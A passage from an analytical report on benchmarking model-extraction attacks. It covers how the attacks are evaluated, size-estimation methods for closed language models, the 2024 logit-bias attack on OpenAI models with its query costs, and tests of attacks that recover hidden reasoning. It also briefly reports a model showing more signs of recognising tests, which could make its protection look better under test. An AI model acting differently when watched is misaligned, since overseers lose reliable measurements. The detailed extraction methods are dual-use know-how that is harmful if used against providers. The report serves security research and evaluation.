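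Even the most common target can differ a lot between papers. Two papers could both report an attack on "ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10" when only one of the targets started from pre-trained weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, one substitute's fidelity was about 17 points lower when the target was pre-trained. Yet only seven of the 47 papers mention whether the target was pre-trained. Of those seven, one trained it from scratch, three used pre-trained weights, and three tried both.

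Researchers sensibly keep choosing CIFAR-10 because comparing a new attack with an older one requires the older one's dataset. Each paper that reuses it gives the next researcher another reason to do the same. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reusing earlier targets for comparison and adding harder ones. Doing both seems right, since the harder targets show whether the results generalise.

The published attacks are probably also skewed towards methods that suit CIFAR-10, which 38 papers have used. Researchers adjust a method until it works on their target, and may never publish one that doesn't.

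Test conditions can be as unrepresentative as the targets. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey about access to deployed models. The most common answer was that outsiders couldn't query the model at all, and the second most common was that they could send unlimited queries. Some respondents reported limits below 1,000 or even below 100. Most of the experiments in the 47 papers used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. Researchers who run their own target can send that many freely, so they have to set a realistic limit themselves.

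### How the better attack can look worse

An uneven mix of targets can reverse a ranking. Suppose two research teams each test an attack on 100 targets (an invented number), the first team mostly on open targets and the second mostly on closed ones.

| | Open targets | Closed targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 73 of 100 (73%) |
| Attack B | 9 of 10 (90%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

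Attack B has a higher success rate than attack A on both open and closed targets, but A's overall rate is almost three times as high. This is because open targets are much easier for both attacks, and A's team tested nine times as many of them as B's team did. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to calculate the rates separately and then combine them in the proportions of the population that one cares about. If a share $w$ of that population is open, the expected success rate is

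$$R = w\,r_{\text{open}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{closed}}$$

With 20% open and 80% closed targets, A's rate is $0.2\times 80\% + 0.8\times 10\% = 24\%$, and B's is $0.2\times 90\% + 0.8\times 20\% = 34\%$. B leads by ten points on each kind of target, so its lead is the same for any mix.

In other cases the ranking depends on $w$. An attack that succeeded on 95% of open and 5% of closed targets would beat B only if more than 75% of the targets were open. Someone who owns mostly closed models and someone who hosts mostly open ones could then rank the two attacks differently and both be right.

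Reweighting removes the effect of the mix, but it can't make up for a small sample. A's 10% on closed targets comes from one success in ten attempts. If its true rate were 20%, the same as B's, it would still have about a 38% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. B's ten-point lead has a standard error of almost nine points, which is too large to say which is better. Running A on more closed targets would reduce the uncertainty fastest, since another hundred open ones would hardly help.

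Many attacks have no results for closed targets, so one can give only a range for their overall success rate, as with attacks that have no code. For example, if 80% of a population is closed, an attack that succeeds on 80% of open targets would succeed on between 16% and 96% of the whole population.

The weights should come from the population being studied. A company that wants to know its own risk can count its own models. For phone apps, researchers can sample an app store and weight each model by downloads. Online language models are harder to weight, but platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies, could count the requests each model receives. Their customers are mostly developers, so those counts would misrepresent people who use a chatbot through its maker's website. Weighting by requests also measures something different from weighting by number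 of products, because a few popular services receive a large share of all requests.

Weighting by the differences that affect the attack would be better still. An open-weight model behind strict query limits may be harder to copy than a closed model that returns probabilities to anyone. The interface, the defences and the type of model are more informative than the categories "open" and "closed", which are convenient when nothing else is known. A benchmark that publishes results for each target lets readers choose their own categories and weights.

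### Estimating width, depth and size with NightVision

Some attacks need open models for calibration. Researchers measure something visible, such as response time, on open models whose size they know. They fit a formula that links this measurement to size and use it to estimate the size of a closed model. The estimate is reliable only if the formula also holds for closed models. Reweighting can't correct such a method, because there are no checked results for closed models to weight.

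NightVision (Ellis et al., July 2026) estimates a language model's hidden dimension (how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally), depth (its number of layers) and total number of parameters. The attacker must be able to see the probability of each token the model chooses and time the model's responses.

The hidden dimension comes from linear algebra. In its last step, a model multiplies a list $h$ of $d$ internal numbers by a fixed table of weights $W$, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary:

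$$z = Wh$$

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but all their scores follow from those $d$ numbers. If $d$ were 2, and the scores for two prompts were not multiples of each other, the scores for any third prompt would be a weighted sum of theirs. In general, a table with one row of scores per prompt has at most $d$ linearly independent rows, and with enough prompts and tokens, the number of independent rows equals $d$.

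Researchers used this idea on commercial services in 2024, reconstructing the scores with an option that let customers adjust the odds of particular tokens. Providers have since removed or restricted that option. NightVision collects its data more slowly, by sending each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times and recording the probability of the token that comes back. It then keeps a set of prompts and tokens for which it has the probability of every token after every prompt. Rounding errors blur the count, so the program looks for the point where the signal fades into noise and rounds the count there up to a multiple of 128.

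For depth, NightVision uses the time $T$ that a model takes to read a prompt of $\ell$ tokens and return one token. For long prompts, this is roughly

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Ellis and colleagues find $\beta$ and $\alpha$ by timing open models, then solve for the target's $L$. The last step assumes that the target is built like Meta's Llama models. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the total number of parameters is about $2Vd + 13Ld^2$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

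NightVision was tested on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, and on no closed models. The paper reports two sets of average errors.

| Property | Headline error | Error for larger models, with the estimated hidden dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 23% (all 32 models) | About 40% |
| Depth | About 53% (models above 3 billion parameters) | About 25% |
| Number of parameters | About 53% (models above 3 billion parameters) | About 65% |

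The headline errors for depth and size apply only when the attacker already knows the hidden dimension. The last column is closer to a real attack, because errors in the first stage carry over to the second. Oddly, the depth estimates are more accurate there, possibly because errors in the two stages partly cancel or because the averages cover different models.

A simple baseline makes NightVision's results for the hidden dimension less impressive. Guessing 2,048 for every model would be exactly right for 11 of the 32, compared with four for NightVision, though the guess's average error would be higher, at 41% rather than 23%. For the 19 models above 3 billion parameters, always guessing 2,560 would give an average error of about 30%, compared with NightVision's 40%, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same models. These guesses are somewhat unfair because they were chosen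 using the correct answers, but they work only because the targets are so alike, with hidden dimensions between 576 and 4,096. A fixed guess would do much worse on a more varied set of models, and NightVision might look better.

The 32 models also have limited variety, since 12 are Alibaba's Qwen models and another 12 are IBM's Granite models. Four of the Granite models have the same depth, hidden dimension and layer proportions, so the average includes nearly the same test four times. Ellis and colleagues developed the method on seven separate models, but most of those came from the same two families.

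### Would NightVision work on a closed model?

The first stage fails if the service returns only text. Ellis and colleagues consider it standard for current services to also return the probability of the chosen token. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, describes services as typically returning only text. Both can be true of different providers, so an attacker would have to check each service.

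Very large models are also a problem, because a larger hidden dimension requires more data. Even at the maximum budget, the program searched for Llama 3.1 8B's hidden dimension between 1,655 and 3,077, but the true value is 4,096. The program would probably also underestimate a hidden dimension above 4,096 in a closed model.

The timing stage has a more basic weakness, because the slope of the timing curve depends on $\beta L$, and $\beta$ depends on the hardware and the serving software. If a closed service runs twice as fast as the machines used for calibration, the model will appear half as deep as it is. Ellis and colleagues correct for this by timing other models on the target's platform. The correction worked between two types of Nvidia GPU, where errors stayed at about 50%. To use it on a closed service, a customer would need access to several other models on the same hardware. The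 tests also ran each model on a single GPU with one request at a time, whereas a busy service may split a model across many GPUs and process many customers' requests together.

A closed model may also have an unusual design. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a different timing formula because some of their layers process long prompts with less computation. Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token, are a bigger problem for estimating size. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the default formula gives about 3.2 billion parameters instead of the actual 30.5 billion, even with the correct depth, hidden dimension and vocabulary. When Ellis and colleagues had a model's real proportions, they used those instead of the defaults. No outsider could do that for a closed model, so the published size errors may be too low.

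### Estimating size from memorised text

Nikolić's method, published in May 2026, requires only the text a model produces. It relies on larger models memorising more of their training text. It gives a model the first 4 to 24 words of passages from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and has it predict the next word. Four obscure recent texts are used to measure how well the model guesses when it hasn't memorised the passage.

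This produces 444 accuracy figures per model. A standard technique, principal component analysis, combines them into the single score $z$ that best separates the models. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models (dense models use all their parameters for every token):

$$\text{size in billions} \approx 41.18\,e^{0.62z}$$

Each extra point of $z$ multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. To check the curve, Nikolić left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the rest. Every prediction was within a factor of two.

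Mixture-of-experts models don't fit the curve, so Nikolić claims only a lower bound on their size. The bound is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats at recalling the texts, whichever is higher. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed sizes.

The closest of these bounds is probably wrong. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, and halves the curve's estimate of 302 billion to get a lower bound of 151 billion. But the experts share some layers, and Mistral, which made the underlying model, gives the total as 141 billion, which is below that bound. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't appear larger than it is, yet the curve's estimate was far too high even compared with the listed figure. Halving the estimate hid this error by bringing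 it below 176 billion.

The curve is also weakest where the largest closed models are likely to be. Only two of the 19 dense models have more than 124 billion parameters, and both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the calibration above that size depends on a single pre-trained model. When Nikolić left one of the two out to test the curve, the other was still used to fit it.

### What the bounds imply for closed models

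Nikolić applied the method to 21 closed models. The bounds were 433 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview, and 111 billion for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies can check these bounds without the true sizes. Within most product lines, the more expensive models got higher bounds, which is mildly encouraging. But those models are usually more capable too, and better training could also raise their scores.

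Nikolić infers from the equal bounds for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger. Lower bounds can't show that. The open models Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, both have about a trillion parameters, but their bounds are 405 billion and 111 billion. GPT-5.4 has the same bound as MiMo-V2-Pro and could be just as large.

Differences between open and closed models matter less if they make a model look smaller, because a lower bound on its size stays true. A model could look smaller if its owner had trained it to forget famous texts, fine-tuned it heavily for programming, or added a filter that blocks long-known passages. The bound could be false if a difference makes the model look larger. For example, a service could search for the passage online, or its developer could have trained on the classics unusually often. Hidden reasoning could also raise the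 score, so Nikolić excluded models whose reasoning customers can't switch off, including Google's Gemini Pro.

Nikolić did test one assumption on closed models, that all models saw the famous texts about equally often. If so, the models should agree on which texts are easiest to complete, and they do, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 across all pairs of models. However, a developer who used every famous text twice as often would probably get the same ranking with higher scores. The models may also agree because some texts are easier for any model to predict. The agreement is consistent with the assumption but doesn't test whether some models saw the texts more often overall, which matters most for estimating size.

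Li measures memory differently, with 1,400 factual questions that range from well known to very obscure. Li also calibrated the method on a much broader set of models, 93 open models from 19 developers, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so an estimate of 100 billion parameters means roughly 33 to 300 billion. Refusals can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points, so Li treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

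The fit may look somewhat better than it is, because Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also selects questions on which the larger models do better.

For one of OpenAI's "mini" models, Nikolić reports a lower bound of 12 billion parameters and quotes a figure of 137 billion from Li's method. Both could be correct, since a lower bound can be far below the true size. The 137 billion may also be out of date, because Nikolić describes a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers and Li no longer applies that penalty.

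More open models could make such methods more trustworthy even if no company reveals a closed model's size. Both researchers test by leaving out one model at a time, so the formula may have been fitted to other models from the same developer. A harder test would leave out all of a developer's models at once. Of the 21 closed models in Nikolić's study, 14 come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company has a model among the 19 used to fit the curve.

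## How can attacks on closed models be tested?

Testers can measure fidelity despite the secrecy that keeps outsiders from checking Nikolić's size bounds. They send the same questions to the closed service and the substitute model, then compare the substitute's answers with the service's, which are the ground truth.

Even a fidelity test requires the service to stay the same throughout, and owners don't always announce changes. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o came in three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. Owners also retire old models, including both versions of GPT-3.5 that differed so much on prime numbers, so nobody can repeat that test.

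Hidden defences make failures hard to interpret. If an attack fails, the model may be robust to it, a filter may have altered the answers, or the provider may have flagged the tester's account. A defence can also make a failed attack look like a success. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) add fake dimensions to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, so that its hidden dimension appears to be 1,024 instead of 768. An attacker would get a clear but wrong number and have no reason to doubt it.

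Developers may also forbid the test. Most query attacks work by training a model on the target's outputs, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that copying a model this way often breaches the developer's terms of use or licence.

### Should a benchmark leave closed models out?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most scientific comparisons. They accept closed models for existence proofs, which show only that something can happen. They consider them suitable for comparing models "only in principle", once two problems have been dealt with. One is that a model can change without notice. The other, which they call the credit assignment problem, is that outsiders can't tell whether an answer reflects the model or the prompts, filters and tools around it. Providers could largely solve the first problem by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping it available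 for a reasonable period and assuring them that it hasn't changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does this. They also note that ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language technology, advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

A benchmark without closed models leaves out the systems that attackers most want to copy, as Carlini and colleagues argued two years earlier. They agree that it is useful to know how to steal a network with three layers and 100 neurons, but say that researchers must at some point find out whether attacks work on the largest commercial models. Liang, Pang and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about laboratory tests in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*. For example, some attacks send artificial images that look like random noise, which commercial services reject, so such an attack could score well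 in the laboratory and never get a usable answer from a real service.

The reply is stronger for security than for most research on language models. A successful attack on a closed service is an existence proof, a kind of evidence that Michaelov and colleagues accept. The credit assignment problem also matters less, because an attacker faces the whole product, including its filters, and the owner wants to know whether that product is vulnerable. Michaelov and colleagues also allow that researchers could compare closed models as complete products if the versions stayed fixed.

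Version changes are the main remaining difficulty, but a tester can reduce their effect. She can alternate between attacks on the same days instead of running them months apart. She can also send the same control questions at the start and the end. If an update changes 1% of a classifier's answers, 300 control questions give her a 95% chance of noticing ($1-0.99^{300}$). With a chatbot, whose answers vary even without an update, she would have to ask each question many times.

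### How Carlini and colleagues measured GPT-3.5

The best-documented attack on closed language models is by Carlini and colleagues. Like NightVision, it relies on the last step of a language model, in which a fixed table of weights $W$ turns $d$ internal numbers into scores for all tokens. If the attacker collects the scores in a table $Q$, with one column per prompt, the number of linearly independent columns equals the hidden dimension $d$.

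In practice, rounding errors make every column look independent. The attack therefore calculates the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the table, and sorts them from largest to smallest. The values that come from the model are much larger than those that come from rounding, so the attack estimates $d$ as the position $i$ where the ratio $\lambda_i/\lambda_{i+1}$ between neighbouring values is greatest.

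Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open-weight models with hidden dimensions from 768 to 8,192. Five of the estimates were off by at most one. The sixth, for GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768. The researchers looked inside the model and showed that it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions, so the attack had measured it correctly. On a closed model, they could not have distinguished this result from an ordinary error.

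The same table of scores reveals $W$ itself, up to multiplication by an unknown $d\times d$ matrix. To check the result on the open models, the researchers found the matrix that best aligned their copy with the true weights. The remaining error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model. This check requires the true weights, so only the owner of a closed model can run it or help someone else run it.

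No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token, which could push that token into the top five. Within one answer, every log probability $y$ is the token's score minus the same constant. Subtracting one log probability from another removes the constant. For a token $i$ with bias $b$ and a reference token $R$ without one,

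$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - b$$

Each query gave four such differences. Estimating $d$ takes the scores of slightly more than $d$ tokens for each of slightly more than $d$ prompts, or about $d^2/4$ queries. For a hidden dimension of 2,048, that is about a million queries, and the researchers report using fewer than four million on an OpenAI model with that hidden dimension.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
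|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not run) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. The paper gives the sizes of three models that OpenAI has since retired and withholds the other two at OpenAI's request. The main text says both attacks worked on all five models, but the notes to the results say the researchers did not run the layer attack on three of them, to protect the weights. They recovered the last layer of ada and babbage, with an error below 0.0007 after alignment. The abstract's figure of "under \$2,000" is an estimate for the cheaper of the two GPT-3.5 models.

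Readers have to trust OpenAI and the paper's 14 authors, one of whom worked at OpenAI, about the two withheld sizes. But a company has little to gain by confirming a leak, so OpenAI's confirmation is more credible than a report that the attack failed would have been.

Carlini and colleagues tested only these five models because they did not have permission in time to test other commercial models. They think GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were also vulnerable, since both interfaces offered the necessary options, but they report no results for either.

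### What interfaces still expose

Google and OpenAI made this attack harder before the paper appeared. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified providers in December 2023 and gave them the usual 90 days to respond. Google then limited requests that combine the bias option with log probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. The attack is still possible without that combination, but it costs about ten times as much. Anthropic had never offered the bias option, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

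Nobody can now repeat the test on the original services. The interfaces have changed, OpenAI has retired at least three of the models, and the researchers deleted their data. Someone could still rebuild the old interface around an open-weight model, which would be enough to compare this attack with a newer one.

Today's services still reveal more than text. A customer can time the responses, and some services return the probability of each chosen token. NightVision estimates the hidden dimension from those probabilities, but much less accurately than the 2024 attack did. Some services also return summaries of the model's reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026), OpenAI also gives customers the full reasoning in an encrypted block, which their software sends back with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't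 have to store it. Since a provider can withdraw any of these outputs, a published test should list which ones it used and when.

### Commercial classifiers from 2020 to 2023

Liang and colleagues tested whether laboratory results hold for commercial services, and whether the services became harder to copy over time. They studied services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Face++ that recognise emotions in photographs of faces or judge whether a text is positive or negative. In 2023, they sent public photographs and reviews to the services that were still open. Microsoft had closed its emotion service to prevent misuse, so for that service they used answers recorded between 2020 and 2022. They trained substitute models on the answers and measured fidelity on the fifth of each dataset that they had set aside.

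For the three sets of photographs tried on all three services, fidelity was 80–85% for Microsoft and 63–71% for Amazon and Face++. Substitutes for the text services had higher fidelity, at 84–92%. These figures are not a ranking of the companies' security. Microsoft's answers for photographs are older than those of the other two services. Amazon sorts faces into eight emotions and the others into seven, so a substitute has more ways to disagree with Amazon. Some of the agreement would also have occurred without an attack, because a model trained on the photographs' public labels would often match Microsoft's answers.

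The more useful results come from changing the attack while keeping the service fixed:

| Change to the attack | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the substitute, text | +13 to +48 points |
| Pre-training the substitute, photographs | Small gain |
| Also training on photographs without answers | About +1 point (Microsoft), +6 points (Amazon) |
| Choosing queries by active learning | Between −1.4 and +0.8 points |
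| Querying with altered photographs | A gain in some tests, a large loss in others |

Earlier laboratory studies had found larger benefits from the last three. On Face++, altering the photographs cut fidelity from 72.6% to between 42% and 46% in one test with 1,024 queries. Those runs look unstable, though, because the ordinary attack scored 72.6% in them but only 64.3% with about three times as many queries. The true drop in fidelity may therefore be smaller.

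Liang and colleagues also dispute the earlier finding that a substitute benefits from sharing the target's architecture. Apart from AlexNet, a network from 2012, the architectures they compared gave similar results. But they didn't know the architecture of any target, so possibly none of the substitutes matched. Their results therefore show only that the choice matters little to an attacker who has to guess. The CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, where the targets were known, are better evidence that matching doesn't help much.

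The researchers could only guess at the services' defences. Google describes its confidence in words such as "likely" instead of numbers, possibly to make copying harder. When the researchers rounded the other services' numbers in a similar way, fidelity fell by 1.7 points on average for Amazon and hardly at all for Face++.

The recorded answers come from HAPI, an archive of about 1.76 million queries that other researchers had sent to commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Liang and colleagues trained substitutes on each year's answers to follow changes over time. The table shows how much the services' answers changed and how much the attack's fidelity changed with them.

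| Service and data | Years | Same answer in both years | Change in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FER+ (faces) | 2020–2021 | 96.1% | +5.9 points |
| Microsoft, RAF-DB (faces) | 2020–2021 | 99.8% | +1.1 |
| Microsoft, ExpW (faces) | 2020–2021 | 99.4% | +0.4 |
| Google, ExpW (faces) | 2020–2021 | 90.8% | −0.5 |
| Amazon, IMDB (film reviews) | 2020–2021 | 83.2% | −2.4 |
| Amazon, IMDB (film reviews) | 2021–2022 | 99.4% | −0.2 |

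The size of an update is a poor predictor of its effect on the attack. Microsoft's update changed 4% of its model's answers on FER+ and made the model almost 6 points easier to copy, while Google's changed 9% on ExpW with hardly any effect. Microsoft's answers on FER+ had also become 3 points more accurate, and Liang and colleagues think the updated model suited those photographs better. With some 800 test photographs, the increase of almost 6 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the changes of a point or less could well be.

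Someone who had tested one attack on Microsoft's model in 2020 and an equally good one in 2021 would probably have concluded that the second was better, because the model had changed. Control questions would have revealed the change on FER+, but they are less reliable for detecting small updates. On RAF-DB, a set of 300 control questions would have had only about a 50% chance of including one whose answer had changed.

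Liang and colleagues found no clear trend towards stronger protection and suspect that most of the services had no specific defence. The archive can't settle this, because the people who compiled it were not attacking the services and so would not have found out whether providers block customers who do. It also records only the confidence in the top answer, so the researchers had to spread the remaining confidence evenly over the other classes. The results for 2020–2022 are therefore comparable with each other but not with those for 2023.

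The archive is very useful for benchmarking, though, because recorded answers never change. Anyone can train a new substitute on the answers that Microsoft's emotion service gave in 2020, even though the service is closed. Attacks that choose from a fixed pool of inputs, including those with active learning, can use the archive, but it has no answers for attacks that write or alter their own inputs.

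### OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning

The owner of a closed model can run tests that outsiders can't. In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning. The company compared GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model released in September, with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
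|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The attackers saw only what a customer would see and adapted to the responses they got. The percentages are averages over six attacking models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* (2026).

Testing several adaptive attackers is better than replaying a fixed list of old attacks. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is also far too large to be sampling error, unless OpenAI made very few attempts. But both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns. The new model's training, the filters around it and the new limits on the interface may each have contributed, and the published averages don't separate their effects. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is also adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Testing the older model with the new safeguards would show how much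 of the fall is due to the safeguards.

Outsiders can't check the number of attempts, the rule for counting a success or the results for each attacker. If OpenAI had made 500 attempts, 0.2% would be a single success, and the true rate could be as high as 1.1% (at 95% confidence). An average of 0.2% could also mean that five attackers always failed and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time. Real attackers would use the best method they knew, so the highest rate matters more than the average. They would also try more than once, and at 0.2% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would give them an 86% chance of at least one success.

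Even an outsider who repeated the attacks could not score them reliably, because a chatbot asked for its reasoning can invent a plausible version. Only OpenAI can compare the result with what the model generated.

OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If it protects its reasoning better during tests than in ordinary use, the 0.2% is too low for ordinary use. This would affect only the protection from the model's own refusals, since separate filters and interface limits work the same way whether or not the model recognises a test.

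Other companies' claims don't help to put the result in context. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut by 90–99% the amount of data harvested by people copying its models. This figure measures the volume of data taken rather than how often attacks succeed. The volume could fall because attackers moved to another provider, and anonymous sources in the article say that some did. These figures therefore don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic protects its models better.

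### Four ways to check an attack

Testers have four main ways to deal with secret ground truth, which differ in who can verify the result.

| Method | Who can verify the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in target | Anyone | The closed product may behave differently |
| Confirmation by the owner | Only the owner | The owner decides what to confirm and publish |
| Answer committed in advance | Anyone, once the owner reveals it | The committed answer may be false |
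| Trusted third-party tester | The tester | Others depend on the tester's access and independence |

Stand-ins allow the cleanest experiments. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) used one to test nine versions of defences meant for closed services. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B stood in for the closed model, and the attacker trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its answers. Only removing the reasoning from the answers had a large effect on the skill of the attacker's model, lowering its mathematics score to 31.4% from a baseline of 67.8%, but this had no effect on programming. *DistillGuard* changed the defence without changing the model, unlike the published comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the attacker did not try to get round the defences, and both models came from the same family, so the results may not carry over to a determined attacker or a commercial product.

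An owner can confirm whether an attack worked on the product itself, and doing so can take very little work. OpenAI only had to compare five numbers with its records. The owner should confirm only one estimate per attack, because a tester who could keep guessing would soon find the hidden dimension without attacking the model. Selective publication is a larger problem. If owners confirm attacks only on models they are about to retire, or publish only the tests in which their defences worked, the confirmed results will be accurate but unrepresentative.

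Committing to an answer in advance would limit what an owner can change afterwards. Before the test, the owner combines the true answer $a$ with a long random number $r$ and publishes a fingerprint of the two,

$$c = \text{Hash}(a, r)$$

A hash function is easy to calculate, but it is practically impossible to reverse it or to find a different answer with the same fingerprint. When the owner later reveals the answer $a$ and the random number $r$, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint $c$ and check that the answer hasn't changed. The random number is essential because there may be few possible answers. If hidden dimensions are multiples of 128 up to 16,384, there are only 128 possibilities, and without $r$ an attacker could immediately calculate all their fingerprints and see which one matches $c$.

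This method suits secrets that lose their value, such as the sizes of models that the owner will retire in a year or two. Carlini and colleagues could have used it by publishing fingerprints of the two sizes they withheld, which readers could have checked if OpenAI ever released the true figures. But a commitment doesn't prove that the answer was true, and an owner who dislikes the result may never reveal the secret.

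A third-party tester can do the most. With access to the weights under a confidentiality agreement, she can check the result of every attack against the correct answer, keep the model version fixed, and switch each defence on and off separately. She can also compare the model's answers with those of the public service to check that the owner hasn't supplied a safer model than the one customers use. For OpenAI's test, she could have published the number of attempts and the result for each attacker without revealing any reasoning. However, owners have to trust her with their most valuable files, and readers have to trust her independence, especially if the owner pays her.

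Stand-in models are usually enough for comparing attacks, and a few confirmed results on closed services can show whether the attacks rank in the same order there. The best way to compare closed products is to use a third-party tester who treats every owner alike. Having owners test their own products is a poor substitute because each owner chooses its own attackers and measure.

### Permission and disclosure

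In 2026, researchers still depend heavily on the model owner's permission. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from using outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. It is unclear whether a small substitute model that a university trains and then deletes would count as competing. Estimating a model's hidden dimension doesn't involve training another model on its outputs, so this rule seems not to cover it, though other terms might.

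Breaking such a rule is primarily a breach of contract. For a researcher, the most immediate risk is probably a blocked account. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week to stop real extraction campaigns, and a tester who sends many similar queries will look much like a real attacker. A block halfway through an experiment would also spoil the data, because an attack cut off early could appear to have failed.

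Written permission removes most of these risks, but it can bias a benchmark. Owners who expect to do badly have more reason to refuse, so the models whose owners agree may be less vulnerable than the rest. A benchmark should therefore list the owners who refused. Permission can also come with conditions, as it did when OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold two sizes.

Researchers who find a weakness usually tell the provider before they publish. Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked there. Tom's Hardware reports a similar case from 2026, in which independent researchers tested the protection of hidden reasoning at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and published a paper dated 10 August. After the providers acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked.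 OpenAI later investigated and confirmed the weaknesses, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* (2026).

Disclosure protects customers and lets the provider confirm the researchers' results, but it doesn't cancel an earlier breach of the terms unless the provider agrees. Because of disclosure, a successful attack on a closed service has also often stopped working by the time anyone reads about it. Researchers can preserve some of the evidence by recording the interface's options before the provider changes them and running the attack on an open-weight model with the same options. They can then run the same test on later attacks, even after the original weakness is gone.

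## What does an attack cost, and can cost compare different kinds of attack?

Researchers can use fidelity to compare two query attacks on the same target, but not to compare a query attack with one that copies a file or measures a chip's power use. Money could serve as a common unit, because every kind of attack costs the attacker something. Cost also matters to model owners, because someone who can rent a model for $500 a month is unlikely to spend $50,000 copying it for the same use. However, researchers usually report only part of the cost, most often the number of queries.

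### What the attacker pays for

| Cost | When the attacker pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | With every request | $200 to find the hidden dimension of one GPT-3.5 model in the 2024 attack |
| Training | For every substitute | Hours of computing on a rented GPU |
| Failed attempts | Whenever a run or a setting doesn't work | The 19 settings she discards after trying 20 |
| Labour | Partly once, partly for each target | A week spent getting published code to run |
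| Equipment | Once | An oscilloscope for about $1,000 |
| Access | Usually for each target | The local bank account that an app requires before it loads its model |

Some researchers who attacked commercial services have reported what they paid for queries. Oliynyk and colleagues note that these prices exclude the cost of training the substitute and of finding a suitable architecture and settings for it. They also recommend counting the queries an attacker uses to check the substitute's progress. An attacker who trains on 10,000 of the target's answers and checks against another 5,000 has paid for 15,000 queries.

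A paper usually describes the run that worked, so the cost of failed attempts is easy to overlook. An attacker who tries 20 training settings on the same recorded answers pays for the queries once and for the training 20 times. If the provider blocks her account and she has to start again, she pays for some of the queries twice.

Access can cost an attacker more than the rest of the attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, using the original training data instead of similar photographs cut the queries needed for the same fidelity from about 5,000 to 1,000. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries, that saves $4. Obtaining a company's private training data would cost the attacker far more than that, if it were possible at all.

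### Why query counts mislead

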